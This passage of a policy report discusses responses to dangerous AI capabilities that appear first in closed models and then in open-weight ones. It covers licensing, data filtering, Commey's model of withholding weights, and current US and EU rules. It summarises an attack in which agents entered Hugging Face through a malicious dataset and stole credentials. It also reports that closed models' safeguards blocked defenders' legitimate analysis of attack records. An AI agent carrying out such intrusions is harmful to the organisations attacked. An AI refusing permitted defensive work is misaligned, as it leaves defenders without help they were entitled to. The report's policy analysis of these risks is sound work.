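For biological threats, a DNA supplier can probably start checking orders within months if it adopts existing software. But buyers can use a supplier that doesn't check, so the checks work well only when nearly all suppliers do them, which may require a law. Controls on materials, one of the options in NTIA's response grid, may be ready in time if an agency can already add a chemical to a controlled list, but not if it first needs a new statute.

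Developers of open models can also leave dangerous material out of the next model's training data. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the training run's computing power, though it also removed many harmless documents. Some studies found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but another found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It also has to be done before pretraining starts, so a warning can come too late. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and it may already have trained that base when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

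The slowest responses have to start before a specific test result arrives. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but legislators had spent most of a year on it by then. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says defending against a pandemic-level virus would take multiple years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

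Officials can do the slow part of a response in advance. Legislators can give an agency emergency powers years before it needs them, and the agency can then use them within weeks. Governments can also sign access agreements with closed developers, draft alerts and agree on who will verify reported flaws. Most of this work remains useful even if the warning is a false alarm.

### Restricting or licensing powerful weights

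The most direct response is to stop the release. A government could require a licence to publish the weights of any model above a capability threshold. Commey notes that OpenAI, in 2023 testimony to the US Senate, supported licensing or registration for the most capable models. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. According to The Next Web, he gives the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.

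In a July 2026 post, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.) He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He did not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests.

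Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Developers of closed models do stand to gain from restrictions on open ones. That is a reason to have someone else set the threshold and run the tests, but it doesn't affect whether a given model is dangerous.

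A harder problem is that a national rule does not bind foreign developers. The open models that caught up with closed ones in 2026 were Chinese, so an American licence requirement for publishing weights would not have delayed GLM-5.3. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

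A ban on using Chinese open models would not help much either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation. Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using these models would not reduce the danger, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

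A national licence would therefore gain time only when a domestic developer was about to publish a model with a dangerous capability before anyone abroad did. This could happen in biology, where an American non-profit published Evo 2. It could also happen if American developers overtake Chinese ones in open language models.

### Whether defenders need open models

The companies that make and use open models responded to the threat of restrictions with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which was added later.

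The signatories acknowledge that releasing weights carries distinct risks, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes a similar argument from Nvidia that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are slowest when speed matters most.

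The best evidence for this comes from the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The attacking agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's computers, then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so they didn't have to send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

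This case supports access for defenders more clearly than it supports publishing every model. GLM-5.2 could not build a full exploit in the assessment UK AISI and CAISI published a week later, so a threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview would have left GLM-5.2 available. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. As alternatives, Commey suggests that a trusted organisation could keep a private copy for emergencies, or that providers could have a way to lift restrictions quickly for identified responders. Either would have to be in place before an attack.

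Woodward and Rogoyski offer another argument for open weights: governments can cut off access to closed models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell these users apart from others, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without notice. A foreign hospital or software company that relied on early access to prepare for an open release could lose it in the same way, but it could keep running any model it had already downloaded.

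The letter's claim about defenders is still too general. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus with widely available materials. In cybersecurity, a defender with the same model as an attacker can find the same flaw and fix it permanently, but a laboratory cannot vaccinate a country just by downloading a biology model.

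### Strengthening defences and leaving weights alone

Some people accept that powerful models will spread and would focus on making society harder to attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes part of this case in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, arguing that institutions must adapt to widely available AI tools, but it also favours rules based on capability and risk. Better defences work against a Chinese open model, a jailbroken closed one, stolen weights or a skilled human hacker. They do not require governments to agree, and they preserve the benefits of open models.

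The main objection to this approach is that it takes time. Few hospitals can replace their insecure systems in seven months, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software were already too few to fix the flaws that Project Glasswing found. Some harms also have no good defence, such as the use of a person's photographs to make sexual images of them. Those who prefer this approach therefore have the most reason to want early indicators, and to start work before the indicators reach a threshold.

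American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. As a compromise, the Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories using the exemption be required to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese developers published models above the danger threshold.

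The best approach depends on the capability. For hacking, foreign developers are close behind and software fixes last, so giving defenders early access and repairing vulnerabilities faster is a better use of the time than a national licence. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because the harm could be enormous and defences take years to develop. The restriction would still need international agreement to last.

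### Who a restriction delays

Commey's paper turns this dispute into a mathematical model. A developer has finished a model that people could use for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- keep the model behind a controlled service;
- give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights with safeguards at once;
- publish them at once with minimal restrictions.

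The calculation adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, giving less weight to later years. It also subtracts a one-time penalty for releasing weights openly, because nobody can recall them afterward.

Withholding a model does not keep its capabilities from everyone. Sophisticated attackers may steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders may find a substitute too. Commey assumes that each group does so at a constant rate λ, so that

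probability of having a substitute after *t* years = 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

The average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. An immediate release would have given all of them the model, so withholding it for that year would leave 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders with neither the model nor a substitute.

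Withholding a model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers when the attackers find substitutes faster. The reverse can also happen. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, then 82% of attackers still lack one after a year, compared with only 22% of defenders.

Opportunistic attackers would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get, and they have almost no substitutes for it. Withholding the model keeps it from nearly all of them, which can justify withholding it even when this barely slows an intelligence service.

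### A numerical case

Early access gives defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the weights become public after τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose the weights appear after four months, so τ is one third of a year. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which corresponds to an average deployment time of 4.8 months. λ is 0.95, as before. The first part of the formula is 2.5 / 3.45 = 0.72, and the second is 1 − e^(−1.15) = 0.68. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 50%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

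| Average time to deploy protection | Weights public after 4 months | After 8 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13% | 21% | 34% |
| 4.8 months | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| 2.4 months | 72% | 82% | 84% |

In the case with a 50% chance of success, doubling the interval from four to eight months raises that chance to 65%, while deploying fixes twice as fast raises it to 72%. Funding people to write and install fixes may therefore achieve more than a longer delay.

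The two-year row is plausible. Forty-five days after the Mythos Preview announcement, open-source maintainers had fixed 6% of the flaws disclosed to them. At a constant rate, the average flaw would take about two years to fix. The true rate was probably higher, because many of the flaws were disclosed later in those 45 days, but a published fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

### What the model cannot settle

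Under Commey's baseline values, giving defenders early access before publication comes out best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The calculated early-access period is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. It is also far longer than the four to eight months in which other developers are likely to publish an equivalent.

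Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, a controlled service in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values the analyst considers, so they are not probabilities. For example, the controlled service was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges of values were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide.

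When another developer publishes equivalent weights, attackers, defenders and opportunistic misusers can all get them on the same day. The model instead assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, and that opportunistic misuse stays low for as long as the developer withholds its own AI model. It therefore probably overestimates how much one developer can achieve by withholding for longer than the lag.

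Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute;
2. how long defenders need to find one, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
4. how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra protection wider participation produces, and whether attack or defence is cheaper;
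6. how often closed providers block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception.

This list omits the lag because it gives only the date when equivalent weights appear. A spy agency may have the capability earlier, and a small clinic may never be able to use it. The third and sixth quantities look easiest to measure, since software projects record when they fix flaws and providers could record refusals and appeals.

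### What current rules do with a warning

The EU's AI Act comes closest to using results from other developers' models. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", in which case their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk above its training-compute threshold, but the European Commission can also designate a model below it. This matters because the open model Kimi K2.5 probably falls below the threshold.

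The Act defines systemic risk by reference to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, but a danger threshold should stay fixed. An open model that reaches a dangerous level four months after closed models did may no longer match the most advanced ones, so it may fall outside the definition. A panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict or recall it, but a recall would achieve little after the weights had spread.

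California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and notify the state of critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defined catastrophic risk partly as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Summaries covering closed models could give the state an early indicator of risks from future open models. But CalMatters reports that the framework applies to the developer's own models, and the state has no stated duty to warn anyone that open models with similar risks may follow.

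New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). These requirements won't cover smaller companies, even if one of them releases the first open model to match a dangerous closed one.

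The federal executive order of June 2026 contains a capability trigger. Under the order, three agencies must run classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, which could add a month to the warning time. But the scheme is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to license models.

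The White House initially planned to exempt open models made by US companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). The scheme was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not check whether a result from a closed model would lead to any action on open ones.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The companies agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That is 124 days after the signing, about as long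 as the shortest estimates of the lag.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the Chinese developers that led open-weight releases in 2026 signed it.

| Rule | What brings a model or company under it | Public trigger tied to the lag? | Who receives reports or decides |
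|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | No | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Training compute and, for most duties, revenue | No | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue, for developers of frontier models | No | New York State |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified tests of hacking ability | None published | Director of the National Security Agency |
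| White House Accord | The company's signature | No | The companies and their boards |

No public rule makes anyone responsible for acting when a closed model shows what open models will soon be able to do. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would put oversight of leading models in a civilian federal framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), or by about the start of February 2027.

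A law could set a workable trigger without restricting any weights. It could name one agency and require it to act when evaluators find that a closed model has crossed a published threshold. The agency might have a week to alert the companies and hospitals most at risk, and a month to publish an estimate of when open models will catch up. It would then have to report regularly on how many of the planned defences were in place, and assume that open models would catch up in four months unless it had good evidence that they would take longer.
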